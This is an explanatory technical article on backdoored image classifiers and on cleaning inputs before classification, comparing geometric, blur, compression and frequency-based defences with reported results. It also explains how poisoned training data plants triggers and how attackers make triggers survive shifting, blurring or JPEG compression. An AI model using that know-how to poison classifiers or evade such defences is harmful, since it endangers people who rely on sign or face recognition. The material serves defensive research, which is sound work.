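# Removing backdoor triggers from images before classification: transformations, reconstruction and diffusion models

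## Backdoored image classifiers and what it means to clean an input

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "frog" or the name of an employee. It learns from a large set of labelled examples. Someone who can tamper with those examples, or with the training itself, can plant a backdoor. The backdoored classifier then works normally on ordinary images but returns a label of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears.

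Purification is a defence that alters every image before classification so that any trigger fails but the content stays recognisable.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the attack its standard form. It considers a user who pays a cloud service to train a network, or downloads a pretrained one, and checks only its accuracy on held-out images. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy and changes its label to the one the attacker wants. The network is then trained as usual on the original images and the stamped copies. To fit them all, it must learn both what each class looks like and that the corner pattern overrides this. The network has enough capacity to learn both, and in one trained on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer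 filters that apparently responded only to the trigger.

The user's check misses the backdoor because accuracy on clean images barely changes. With a single bright pixel as the trigger, error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits stamped with the pixel. On American traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a sticky note caused the network to classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

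An attacker can succeed with much less control than that. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a training set of some 600,000 gave a success rate above 90% against a face recogniser.

Stamping a patch has a simple formula, which Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, write in essentially this way:

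x′ = (1 − b)·x + b·θ

Here x is the clean image as a grid of pixel values, θ is a grid of the same size that holds the trigger, and x′ is the triggered image. The mask b, also the same size, is 1 where the trigger replaces the original pixel and 0 everywhere else. The dot means multiplication position by position. For a 3 × 3 square on an image of 32 × 32 pixels, b contains nine ones among 1,024 entries, so more than 99% of the image is unchanged. A defender who knew b would know exactly which pixels to discard, but x′ no longer contains the original pixels under the trigger, so the defender could only guess them from the surrounding pixels.

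### What a trigger can look like

Later attackers varied almost every part of this recipe. The main families overlap, and one attack can belong to several:

- A patch trigger sits in a small region, like the BadNets square.
- A blended trigger is a second picture, a Hello Kitty cartoon in one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, mixed faintly into the whole image.
- A warping trigger adds nothing to the image and only bends it: Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, shift the pixels of every picture along the same slight, smooth distortion.
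- A sample-specific trigger differs from one image to the next; Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, use a neural network to hide a short text string in each picture as faint noise.
- A low-frequency trigger consists of gradual changes in brightness or colour, without sharp edges.
- A clean-label attack leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct, so that a person who inspects them finds nothing wrong.
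- A physical-object trigger is a thing in front of the camera, such as sunglasses or a sticker.

For purification, the main distinction is between a patch trigger and a whole-image trigger, which is spread over the entire picture. Blending follows the formula α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the added picture and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it shows. This is the patch formula with the mask set to α everywhere. The attacker alters every pixel, so there is no separate trigger region to find. Warping does not fit the formula, since every pixel in the result comes from the original image. It is also hard to see. When asked to tell altered images from genuine ones, people misjudged 28.0% of the WaNet set, compared with 7.7% or less for four earlier kinds of trigger.

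Blurring and compression mostly remove fine detail, so whether they remove a trigger depends partly on its frequencies. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that the triggers then in use, including faint ones, left strong traces in the high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. A detector trained without those triggers caught 98.5% of them from these traces. The researchers then showed that an attacker can avoid leaving such traces. Smoothing an existing trigger made the attack too weak, so they searched for patterns that were both smooth and effective.

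Unlike the other families, clean-label attacks are defined more by the training images than by how the trigger looks. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first stamped the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. This failed because the network could classify those images by their content, with little need to learn the trigger. The attack worked once they also distorted the poisoned images slightly, which made the content harder to learn from than the trigger. A purifier at test time has to remove whatever pattern the attacker chose, without using the training labels. Turner and colleagues put their pattern in all four corners so that flipping or cropping would not remove it.

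Many defences rely on the trigger being static, with the same appearance and position in training and in attack. Li, Ya and colleagues (2023), in *BackdoorBox*, trace the idea of processing images before classification to the observation that an attack may fail when the trigger shown to the classifier differs from the one used in poisoning. Physical objects look different in every photograph, yet they can still work as triggers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven everyday objects, indoors and outdoors. On one common face-recognition network, with a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects succeeded as triggers 98% to 100% of the time. Earrings succeeded 69% of the time, apparently because the network paid little attention to the edge of the face.

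### What the defender can see

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) sorts defences by how much access the defender has to the classifier and its data. A white-box defender can inspect the classifier's weights and perhaps its training data, while a gray-box defender has only some of this, such as a few trusted images. A black-box defender can only submit images to the classifier and see its outputs. Anyone who rents a classifier through a cloud service is in this position, and most work on purification assumes it.

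Sun and colleagues describe a strict version of the problem, which they call blind. Images arrive in a stream, and the classifier returns a label but no confidence score for each. The defender has no other data and does not know whether the classifier has a backdoor or whether a given image carries a trigger, but must still return an answer for every image. Because the defender cannot tell in advance which images carry a trigger, the clean ones go through the purifier too. If the classifier has no backdoor, purification can damage them without any security benefit.

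The obvious alternative to cleaning suspicious inputs is to refuse them. A detector called STRIP overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks whether the predicted label changes. If it hardly ever does, something in the image is overriding the content, and the system can decline to answer. This leaves clean images unaltered, and a false alarm means only that one image goes unclassified. That may well be the better policy at a passport gate with an officer standing by. But a refused image still contains its trigger, and Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) object in *SemPurify* that this makes it useless for any later task that needs it. Refusal also doesn't always thwart the attacker, since a car that refuses to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it still fails to recognize the sign.

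### Counting a repair

Three measures are common in the literature, all taken after the defence has been applied. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free test images that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. Some papers, including the one by Sun and colleagues, refer to PA as BA.

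A defence should be judged on PA as well as ASR, because it can stop the attack without restoring the correct labels. Suppose that 100 triggered images reach a backdoored classifier whose target label is "airplane", and that none of them shows an airplane. Without a defence, the classifier labels 99 of them "airplane" and one correctly, so ASR is 99% and PA is 1%. If the defender blurs all the images heavily, the classifier labels none of them "airplane", and ASR falls to zero. But it labels only 36 correctly, so PA is 36%. The other 64 get different wrong labels, such as "deer" for a frog or "ship" for a truck. Painting every image grey would also reduce ASR to zero, provided that the classifier does not label a grey image "airplane".

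Miah and Bi (2026) report such results in *Lite-BD*, where they tested ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks the image and pads it back to size, against SIG, an attack that lays faint stripes over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ASR fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but PA was only 36.1%. On traffic signs, ASR fell to zero, but PA was 3.8%, hardly better than picking one of the 43 classes at random. CA in that test was 8.6%, so the defence had badly damaged the clean signs as well. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accordingly count a purification as successful only if the classifier recovers the true class. PA can be roughly judged against CA. When the two are close, the classifier recognises triggered images about as well as clean ones after the defence is applied.

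Papers differ in which images they include when computing ASR. Turner and colleagues count only images that do not already belong to the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), does not exclude target-class images. Including them probably explains why Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 100% together with a PA of 10% for undefended classifiers on CIFAR-10. A tenth of the test images belong to the target class, and for them the attacker's label is also the correct one.

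### The usual test sets

Four collections of images recur in these tests.

| Test set | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Varies; usually resized to 32 × 32 | 43 |
| Imagenette | Everyday objects and scenes, from the larger ImageNet | Varies; 256 × 256 in the tests by Yu and colleagues | 10 |
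| VGGFace2 | Faces | Varies | 9,131 people in the full set; tests may use fewer |

The sizes of the image and the trigger affect the problem. The BadNets patch that Yu and colleagues use measures 2 × 2 pixels on the small images (0.4% of the picture) and 9 × 9 on the large ones (0.1%). Miah and Bi also call their attack BadNets, but their patch on CIFAR-10 is 6 × 6, nine times the area of the 2 × 2 one. The number and kind of classes matter too. A truck is still recognizable when blurred, but two faces may differ only in details that a purifier smooths away or redraws.

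### How much to change

Researchers disagree about how much a defender should alter. Some use only simple operations on the image, such as shrinking, shifting, blurring or compressing it, because these take very little computation and many triggers work only in something close to their original form. Others reply that classifiers are less accurate on images changed this way, and that the defender should adapt the classifier as well, which usually requires more access than a black-box defender has. Sun and colleagues want to repair only the trigger region, using a masked autoencoder (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture), so that the clean parts stay unchanged. Those who favour diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step, would redraw the whole image, since a trigger spread over every pixel leaves no clean part to keep.

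## Moving and resizing the image to break a fixed trigger

In most early attacks, every poisoned training image had the same trigger, a few pixels in the same corner. Geometric defences rely on the network learning little beyond this exact arrangement. If so, moving the whole image by a few pixels should stop the attack, because the subject stays just as recognisable while the trigger is no longer where the network learned to respond to it. The defender would not need to find the trigger or know anything about it.

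### How far a trigger can move

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested what happens when the trigger changes between training and attack. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, with a BadNets-style trigger on a quarter of the training images. The trigger was a 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. They defined a trigger's location as the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that contains it, and its appearance as the colours and arrangement of the pixels in that box. They varied one and kept the other fixed.

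ASR was 100% with the trigger in its original place, but fell below 50% when the trigger was moved by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width. The trigger's grey pixels originally had a brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255. Darkening them weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them did not, which suggests that the network had learned the contrast between the pixels more than their exact shade. So changing the trigger's appearance disables it only if the change goes in the right direction, which the defender does not know.

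The earlier paper *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) found even greater sensitivity to position. The researchers pasted a small butterfly into the bottom left corner of some CIFAR-10 photographs of deer and labelled them "horse". After training, the network classified 99.7% of test deer as horses when the butterfly was in that corner. This fell to 47.8% when the butterfly was one row higher, 14.4% when it was one column to the right, and 4.1% when it was placed at random.

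Photographing a printed image can also break the trigger unintentionally. Li and colleagues printed some CIFAR-10 images that carried their trigger and photographed them from different distances, and the backdoored network classified the photographs correctly.

### Classifying T(x) instead of x

Li and colleagues used these results to derive what they call a transformation-based defence. The defender applies a transformation T, such as a flip or a change of scale, to an image x before classifying it, so the classifier C returns the label C(T(x)) instead of C(x). T changes the whole image because the defender doesn't know where the trigger is and so can't move it alone.

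*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the work, recommends this defence as the first choice for people who use someone else's model through an online interface, because it requires no sample images and no access to the model's weights. It also adds only one operation per image, which takes little compute, and does not depend on which attack was used. The autoencoder defence in BackdoorBox, a toolbox Li and colleagues released in 2023, also works with black-box access but needs sample images for training.

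The defence should also do little harm to accuracy on clean images, because classifiers usually train on randomly shifted, cropped or flipped copies of their data. This practice, called data augmentation, teaches the network to return the same label wherever the object is, which *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes as invariance.

### ShrinkPad step by step

ShrinkPad, one of the two transformations that Li and colleagues tested in detail, has a single setting, the number of pixels by which the image shrinks in each direction. With a setting of 4 and an image of 32 × 32 pixels, it works as follows:

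1. Shrink the image to 28 × 28 by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby original ones.
2. Draw two random whole numbers from 0 to 4, one for the distance from the left edge and one for the distance from the top.
3. Place the small image at that offset in a black 32 × 32 frame.
4. Pass the result to the classifier.

Five horizontal offsets and five vertical ones give 25 possible positions. A 3 × 3 patch shrinks to 3 × 28/32, or about 2.6 pixels across, so its edges mix with the pixels around it. A patch that began in the bottom right corner returns there only when both offsets are 4. In the other 24 positions, it lies up to four pixels further left, further up or both.

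These numbers help separate the effect of moving the patch from that of resizing it. If the shrunken patch still worked whenever it returned to its corner, ASR would be at least 4%. Li and colleagues measured about 1.5% for BadNets, so resizing probably disabled the trigger in many of those cases too. With a setting of 2, the image has only nine possible positions, and four of them leave the patch within one pixel of its old place both horizontally and vertically. ASR at that setting was 22.7% on VGG-19 and 14.9% on ResNet-34.

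This table shows the original CIFAR-10 results for ShrinkPad-4 and a left-right flip. Each cell gives CA, then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | Network | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | VGG-19 | 91.9 / 100 | 91.0 / 1.1 | 87.6 / 1.6 |
| BadNets | ResNet-34 | 94.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.8 | 91.4 / 1.5 |
| Blended patch | VGG-19 | 91.5 / 100 | 91.1 / 0.9 | 88.3 / 1.8 |
| Blended patch | ResNet-34 | 93.1 / 100 | 92.8 / 0.8 | 90.6 / 1.8 |
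| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 91.3 / 95.6 | 90.5 / 95.7 | 87.5 / 3.7 |
| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 93.1 / 98.7 | 92.3 / 98.8 | 89.9 / 4.8 |

ShrinkPad-4 cut ASR by more than 90 percentage points in all six tests and lowered CA by 2.5 to 4.3 points. The autoencoder, which Li and colleagues considered the best preprocessing defence at the time, had a similar ASR but a lower CA in every test. Pruning the network's neurons, or reconstructing the trigger and then repairing the network, worked about as well overall, but both defences require changing the model.

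All three triggers in the table were static patches, a narrower range than the names of the attacks suggest. The blended attack used the same 3 × 3 square as BadNets, at 20% opacity, whereas the original experiments of 2017 mixed a cartoon into the whole picture. The label-consistent attack, the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, used faint patterns in the corners.

The researchers also did not report PA, but they examined which pixels most influenced the network's output. In triggered images, these pixels were mostly in the trigger before ShrinkPad and mostly along the object's outline afterwards. They also compared which internal channels mattered most to the prediction on 100 images, and found that these were much the same for transformed images as for clean ones. Both findings suggest that the network had gone back to classifying images by their content. However, *REFINE* (Chen,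 Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that increasing the padding lowered CA as well as ASR.

### Flipping

A left-right flip has no parameters to set and needs no resizing. On an image 32 pixels wide, it moves a patch 29 pixels, from the three rightmost columns to the three leftmost, and reverses the pattern inside it. This reduced ASR to about 1% for the BadNets and blended patches. CA fell by less than one point, since a mirrored frog or truck still looks like an ordinary frog or truck.

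Flipping is entirely predictable, however, and it does not affect a symmetrical trigger such as Turner and colleagues' four-corner pattern. On VGG-19, the ASR for that trigger was 95.7% with the flip and 95.6% without it. ShrinkPad-4 was effective against it because a 28-pixel image cannot cover all four corners of a 32-pixel frame. ShrinkPad-2 was much less reliable, leaving an ASR of 67.1% on VGG-19 and 24.2% on ResNet-34.

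Flipping also changes the meaning of some images. A mirrored "keep left" sign shows "keep right", and these are separate classes in GTSRB.

### Noise and a majority vote

If small triggers are fragile, random noise might disable them without moving the image. Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020) reasoned in *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting* that an image contains many genuine features and only a few malicious ones, so the right amount of noise should obscure the malicious features before it obscures the genuine ones.

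It is hard to find that amount without knowing the trigger. Their defender makes images with dummy triggers, such as a dot or a small pattern, and plots accuracy on them against the level of noise. The best level differed slightly between dummy triggers, so the defender keeps several of the most effective kinds of noise, some of which alter only part of the image. The system then makes several copies of each incoming image with different noise, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

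Accuracy on images with unknown triggers rose by 91.8% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 50% on CIFAR-10. The procedure took at most 4.2 milliseconds when it processed the copies in parallel and 97.3 milliseconds when it processed them one after another. Sarkar and colleagues reported that it preserved accuracy on clean images.

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) disagreed on that last point in their review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, and considered the loss of clean accuracy too large for practical use. They also objected that the defender has to find the noise level and the number of copies by trial and error, and that the method seems reasonable only for very small triggers. The triggers tested on MNIST covered at most five pixels.

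Experiments by Li and colleagues support the objection about size. They added Gaussian noise to images with their patch triggers. The highest noise level reduced the BadNets model's CA to 36.4% but left its ASR at 100%. Voting could not have helped there, because every noisy copy would have received the attacker's label. Random changes of hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left ASR above 92% for all three attacks. Li and colleagues therefore recommended geometric changes, which alter the trigger's location and often its appearance.

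Noise did no better against triggers that were part of a face. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial expressions and photo filters as triggers. Even the best noise level corrected no more than about 20% of images with raised eyebrows or a slightly open mouth, so voting looked unpromising. Noise completely suppressed a trigger filter that makes the whole face look younger, but CA fell from 94% to 54%.

### Why a shifted trigger may still work

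Geometric defences work only if the classifier still recognises a shifted object but does not respond to a shifted trigger. The design of an ordinary image classifier does not guarantee this. A convolutional network such as VGG-19 applies the same small filters at every position, so it could in principle recognise a trigger anywhere. Whether it does depends largely on the images it was trained on.

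In the experiments that established the sensitivity to position, Li and colleagues added a four-pixel border to each clean image, cut out a random 32 × 32 section, and then stamped the trigger on it. The position of objects such as frogs and trucks therefore varied slightly, while the trigger stayed in exactly the same place. According to Li and colleagues, most existing implementations required this order because they could add the trigger only at the end of the sequence of transformations, whereas BackdoorBox allows it at any point.

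An attacker who only contributes poisoned images to a dataset has no such control, because the trigger is already in the picture when the victim's training program shifts and crops it. With the same four-pixel border, there are 81 possible crops. A 3 × 3 patch in the bottom right corner remains whole in 25 of them, shifted zero to four pixels left and zero to four pixels up. ShrinkPad-4 produces the same 25 displacements. Training would therefore cover nearly everything the defence can do to the patch, apart from the slight shrinking.

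The other 56 crops cut off part or all of the patch, which makes the backdoor harder to learn. For this reason, Turner and colleagues warned in 2019 that augmentation might obscure the trigger and weaken the attack. Ordinary augmentation can therefore prevent a patch backdoor from forming, or it can produce one that still works when the patch is shifted.

In the butterfly experiment, the trigger was placed at random positions in the test images. It worked on 98.0% of them when its position had also varied in the training images, compared with 4.1% when it had always been in one corner. The dataset, classes and training settings were the same. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* describes nine backdoors, all trained with varied positions. Seven of them still had an ASR above 65% when only the central 64% of the trigger was present.

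The defence relies on the trigger's brittleness, which comes mainly from how the attacker prepared the training images. An attacker can remove this brittleness by transforming the poisoned images, as Li and colleagues pointed out when they proposed the defence. If a defender rents a classifier and knows nothing about its training, a low attack success rate against a static trigger is therefore weak evidence that the defence will work against the trigger they may face.

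### Patches and whole-image triggers

Moving a 3 × 3 patch by three pixels in any direction takes it entirely off its original position. A whole-image trigger has no single position to leave. For a blended trigger, the effect of the defence follows from the formula for blending. Shrinking and padding act on each pixel value in proportion, so transforming the mixture gives the same result as transforming its two parts separately:

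T(α·k + (1 − α)·x) = α·T(k) + (1 − α)·T(x)

The added picture, k, is still mixed in at strength α after the transformation, so it is no fainter relative to the content. The defence's effect depends on how much T(k) resembles k. If k consists of smooth changes in brightness, shifting it by four pixels barely changes it, and the network may still respond. If k is fine noise, neighbouring pixels are nearly unrelated, so a small shift produces an effectively different pattern.

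In the original paper's only test of this kind, Li and colleagues replaced their square with a universal adversarial perturbation, a noise pattern computed to mislead a classifier on many different images. Flipping reduced ASR from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34. ShrinkPad-4 reduced it to 12.4% and 6.2%, several times the ASR that remained with the BadNets square. Regular patterns can also fail, as SIG's stripes did in the later test by Miah and Bi.

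Whole-image triggers also have an advantage during training, because any crop still contains part of them. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) compared clean-label attacks with and without random rotation, cropping and flipping of the training images. With these augmentations, ASR fell only from 95.5% to 93.4% for a whole-image trigger. It fell from 15.0% to 10.5% for a fixed trigger, though that attack was already weak without them. ASR for a third attack rose from 41.3% to 63.3%, so the augmentation that makes a classifier tolerant of shifted objects can also strengthen a backdoor.

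## Blurring, compression, rescaling and frequency filtering

Shifting or flipping an image keeps nearly all of its detail, so these changes don't stop a trigger that still works in a new position. Other defences remove detail. Slightly blurring a photograph of a frog may erase a faint noise pattern while leaving the frog easy to recognise. If most triggers consist largely of fine detail, removing it from every image should disable them.

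### Fine detail as high frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times brightness rises and falls over a given distance in an image. It is low across a clear sky, where brightness changes gradually, and higher across a striped shirt, where brightness rises and falls every few pixels. A pattern that switches between light and dark at every pixel has the highest frequency that a grid of pixels can hold. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard calculation in image compression, describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It gives a number, called a coefficient, for the strength of each wave, and the reverse calculation turns the coefficients back into the image.

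Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, because colours tend to change gradually and sharp edges take up little of the picture. On average, each doubling of the frequency cuts the strength to about a quarter. Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared the average DCT coefficients of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and of 1,000 photographs of celebrities with those of copies containing triggers. All eight triggers they examined, including a BadNets square, a watermark and faint computed noise, left high-frequency traces.

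The DCT is linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's. A small patch has sharp edges and covers only a few pixels, so it contains many frequencies, including high ones. Faint noise varies almost independently between pixels, so much of it is high-frequency too. Zeng and colleagues also found high-frequency traces in images blended with a Hello Kitty cartoon, and attributed them to mixing two unrelated pictures. But a weighted sum cannot contain frequencies that neither picture has, so the cartoon's hard outlines are probably the main cause.

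These traces are much easier to detect in the coefficients than in the pixels. The researchers' detector, which used the coefficients, caught 90.5% of the CIFAR-10 images with a BadNets square, while a detector that used the pixels caught 1.4%.

However, the trace that reveals a trigger is not necessarily what the classifier responds to. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested this more directly by removing high frequencies from triggered images before classification. ASR dropped significantly, which suggests that for many invisible triggers the classifier had learned the fine detail. The researchers also compressed poisoned training images, as happens when people save photographs as JPEGs. Stronger compression made it harder to plant a backdoor.

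Smooth triggers are the exception, because they have hardly any fine detail to lose, so a defence that removes only fine detail should have little effect on them. Zeng and colleagues built one by starting from a blank image. Picture by picture, they computed the small change that would push an existing classifier towards the target label, passed it through a low-pass filter, which keeps only the low frequencies, and added the result to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the finished trigger had an ASR of 97.3%, and clean accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% for a classifier without a backdoor. Five ordinary patterns that they had only smoothed averaged an ASR of 75.5% and reduced clean accuracy to 76.3%.

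### What a blur does

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. A neighbour at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), so a larger σ means a stronger blur. With σ = 1 and a window of 3 × 3 pixels, the central pixel contributes 20% of the result, each of its four nearest neighbours 12% and each diagonal neighbour 8%.

Suppose the trigger is a faint chessboard that makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and slightly darker. In any window, the central and diagonal pixels change in one direction and have a total weight of about 50.5%, while the four nearest neighbours change in the other direction and have a total weight of about 49.5%. These changes nearly cancel, so the blur leaves less than 1% of the pattern's contrast.

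A plain 3 × 3 white square on a dark background keeps much more of its contrast under the same blur. Its central pixel has only white neighbours and does not change. The middle pixel of each side keeps 73% of its contrast, and each corner keeps 53%.

*Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack that adds such a chessboard pattern to 20 correctly labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The table below gives the measured results and the share of the pattern's contrast that each filter leaves, calculated from the filter's weights. A mean filter takes the unweighted average of the pixels in its window.

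| Filter | Contrast left | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Mean filter, 3 × 3 | 11% | 93.0% | 65.1% |
| Mean filter, 5 × 5 | 4% | 88.4% | 1.2% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3, σ = 1 | 0.9% | 93.1% | 0.7% |

The trigger worked as well as before even after losing two thirds of its contrast, so the benefit of blurring is far from gradual. The larger mean filter lowered CA by almost five points more than the stronger Gaussian blur and still left more of the pattern, so a defender gains little from destroying more of the image if the filter does not match the trigger. A chessboard with squares of 2 × 2 pixels keeps about 20% of its contrast after the blur with σ = 1. Its ASR was 70.8%, but the attacker had also poisoned 100 images instead of 20.

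Earlier tests with more visible triggers had discouraged researchers from relying on blur. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) reports that Gaussian blur lowered ASR faster than accuracy, but that accuracy had dropped below 65% by the time ASR was below 20%.

### What a median filter does

A median filter sorts the pixels in a window by brightness and gives the central pixel the middle value. A single bright pixel on a dark background is never the middle of nine values, so a 3 × 3 median filter erases it, whereas a blur only spreads it out.

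A 3 × 3 white square is harder to remove. A median filter with a 3 × 3 window removes its corners, because only four of the nine pixels in the window around each corner are white. The other five pixels stay white and form a cross. A 5 × 5 window erases the whole square, since at most nine of its 25 pixels are white. But removing a 5 × 5 square requires a 9 × 9 window, which is more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image and would also erase much of a small object, such as a frog.

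In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared 71 image transformations against three attacks, with 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each. They kept the transformations that left accuracy above 70% in every test and ranked them by average ASR. Three of the top six combined a median filter with a change of brightness or size. The best of these brightened the image and then applied a 5 × 5 median filter. It reduced ASR from 98% to 28.5% for a small trigger in the corner, but only from 98.5% to 68% for faint noise and from 100% to 82% for a watermark across the picture. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by 8 to 11 points. The researchers concluded that altering the input was not enough by itself, so they also retrained the classifier.

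### What JPEG compression does

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and computes the DCT of each block. It then divides every coefficient c by a step size q and rounds the result to a whole number. When someone opens the file, the program multiplies by q again:

c′ = q · round(c/q)

JPEG's quantization steps are generally larger for high frequencies, and a lower quality setting makes all of them larger. For example, a frequency component might be absent from the original image and have a step of 40. Faint noise that gives it a coefficient of 15 is removed, because 15/40 rounds to zero. A bold patch that gives it a coefficient of 150 survives, because 150/40 rounds to 4, which decodes to 160. JPEG compression therefore works best against faint triggers with fine detail.

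*Checkerboard* found that compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the ASR of its chessboard pattern below 1% on CIFAR-10, and CA at quality 85 was still 92.4%. On a larger dataset with 100 classes, quality 85 also kept ASR below 1% and lowered CA by less than half a point. No other result supports removing fine detail more strongly, since the defence is built into ordinary software and barely affects clean images. However, it depends on the quality setting, and at 95, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 44.8%.

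Large areas of colour withstand compression. The attack in *FIGhost* (2025) marks traffic signs with fluorescent ink, and its ASR stayed above 96% on all four models after JPEG compression. The researchers had also compressed the training images, so the models may have learned the trigger in its compressed form. For backdoors in object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image, *BadDet+* (2026) reports only a modest drop in ASR and a substantial drop in detection accuracy. Attackers can also train a backdoor to withstand compression, as *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) showed.

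### Lite-BD: rescaling, then searching the frequencies

Lite-BD, a black-box defence that Miah and Bi published in 2026, extends these simple filters to replace the lost detail with new detail and to remove low frequencies as well as high ones.

Miah and Bi first compared ten pairs of operations. Each pair alters an image and then undoes the alteration as far as possible, so that the classifier still receives an image in its usual format. They tested the pairs against five attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and shrinking followed by enlarging reduced ASR the most. With only 100 images, a measured ASR of 10% is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 17%, so the results can be used to separate good operations from poor ones but not to reliably rank those with similar ASRs.

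Halving an image's width and height by averaging replaces each 2 × 2 block with one pixel, which erases any pattern that alternates at every pixel. Ordinary enlargement would then give the classifier a blurred image. Lite-BD instead enlarges the image with a super-resolution network, which adds fine detail based on what such detail usually looks like in other photographs, a modest use of a generative prior. The network has not learned the attacker's pattern, so it is unlikely to recreate a trigger that the shrinking has erased.

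Stage 1 can be written as:

x₁ = U(Dₛ(x))

Here Dₛ is a random downscaling operation with ratio s, and U is the super-resolution network, either Real-ESRGAN or SwinIR. Both networks are available pretrained, so the defender needs no images of their own. A smaller s removes more of the trigger and more of the content, which lowers both ASR and PA. Miah and Bi recommend an intermediate value.

Stage 2 searches for a trigger that occupies a particular band of frequencies. For an image z, it works as follows:

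1. Compute the Fourier transform F(z), which, like the DCT, splits the image into waves. Arrange the coefficients with the lowest frequency in the centre, so that the frequency at position (u, v) is the distance r = √(u² + v²).
2. Divide this plane into concentric rings. For ring k, between the radii rₖ₋₁ and rₖ, make a mask Mₖ that is 0 where rₖ₋₁ ≤ r < rₖ and 1 everywhere else.
3. Multiply by the mask and transform back: zₖ = F⁻¹(Mₖ · F(z)). The result is the image without band k.
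4. Submit zₖ to the classifier, which takes one query per band.

A mask of this kind is called a band-stop filter. Unlike a blur, it can remove low or middle frequencies and keep the fine detail, so it has some chance of removing a smooth trigger.

Miah and Bi tested the stages separately and together on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack, using Real-ESRGAN. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of at least 99.7%. Each cell gives PA, then ASR, in per cent.

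| Attack | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.9 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 98.2 | 92.1 / 1.7 |
| Blended | 84.1 / 3.8 | 14.2 / 84.2 | 84.5 / 1.4 |
| WaNet | 87.8 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 98.2 | 89.3 / 4.3 |
| Clean-label | 86.8 / 0.0 | 6.9 / 95.1 | 86.8 / 0.0 |
| BppAttack (reduces the number of shades) | 90.7 / 2.4 | 3.5 / 98.7 | 90.7 / 1.2 |
| Trojan (pattern chosen to excite certain neurons) | 79.9 / 11.3 | 27.2 / 69.1 | 83.7 / 3.6 |
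| Poison Ink (colours the outlines of objects) | 78.4 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 88.0 | 85.4 / 5.8 |
| LF (smooth low-frequency pattern) | 7.5 / 94.4 | 68.9 / 21.1 | 74.8 / 11.1 |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 4.4 / 95.3 | 63.2 / 3.2 | 48.4 / 22.6 |

Averaged over the nine attacks, the full defence gave a PA of 81.7% and an ASR of 5.7%. Rescaling provided most of the protection against seven of them, including WaNet, whose slight distortions have no sharp edges. It barely affected LF, as expected from the frequency account for a smooth trigger, and the defence relied on the band search against that attack.

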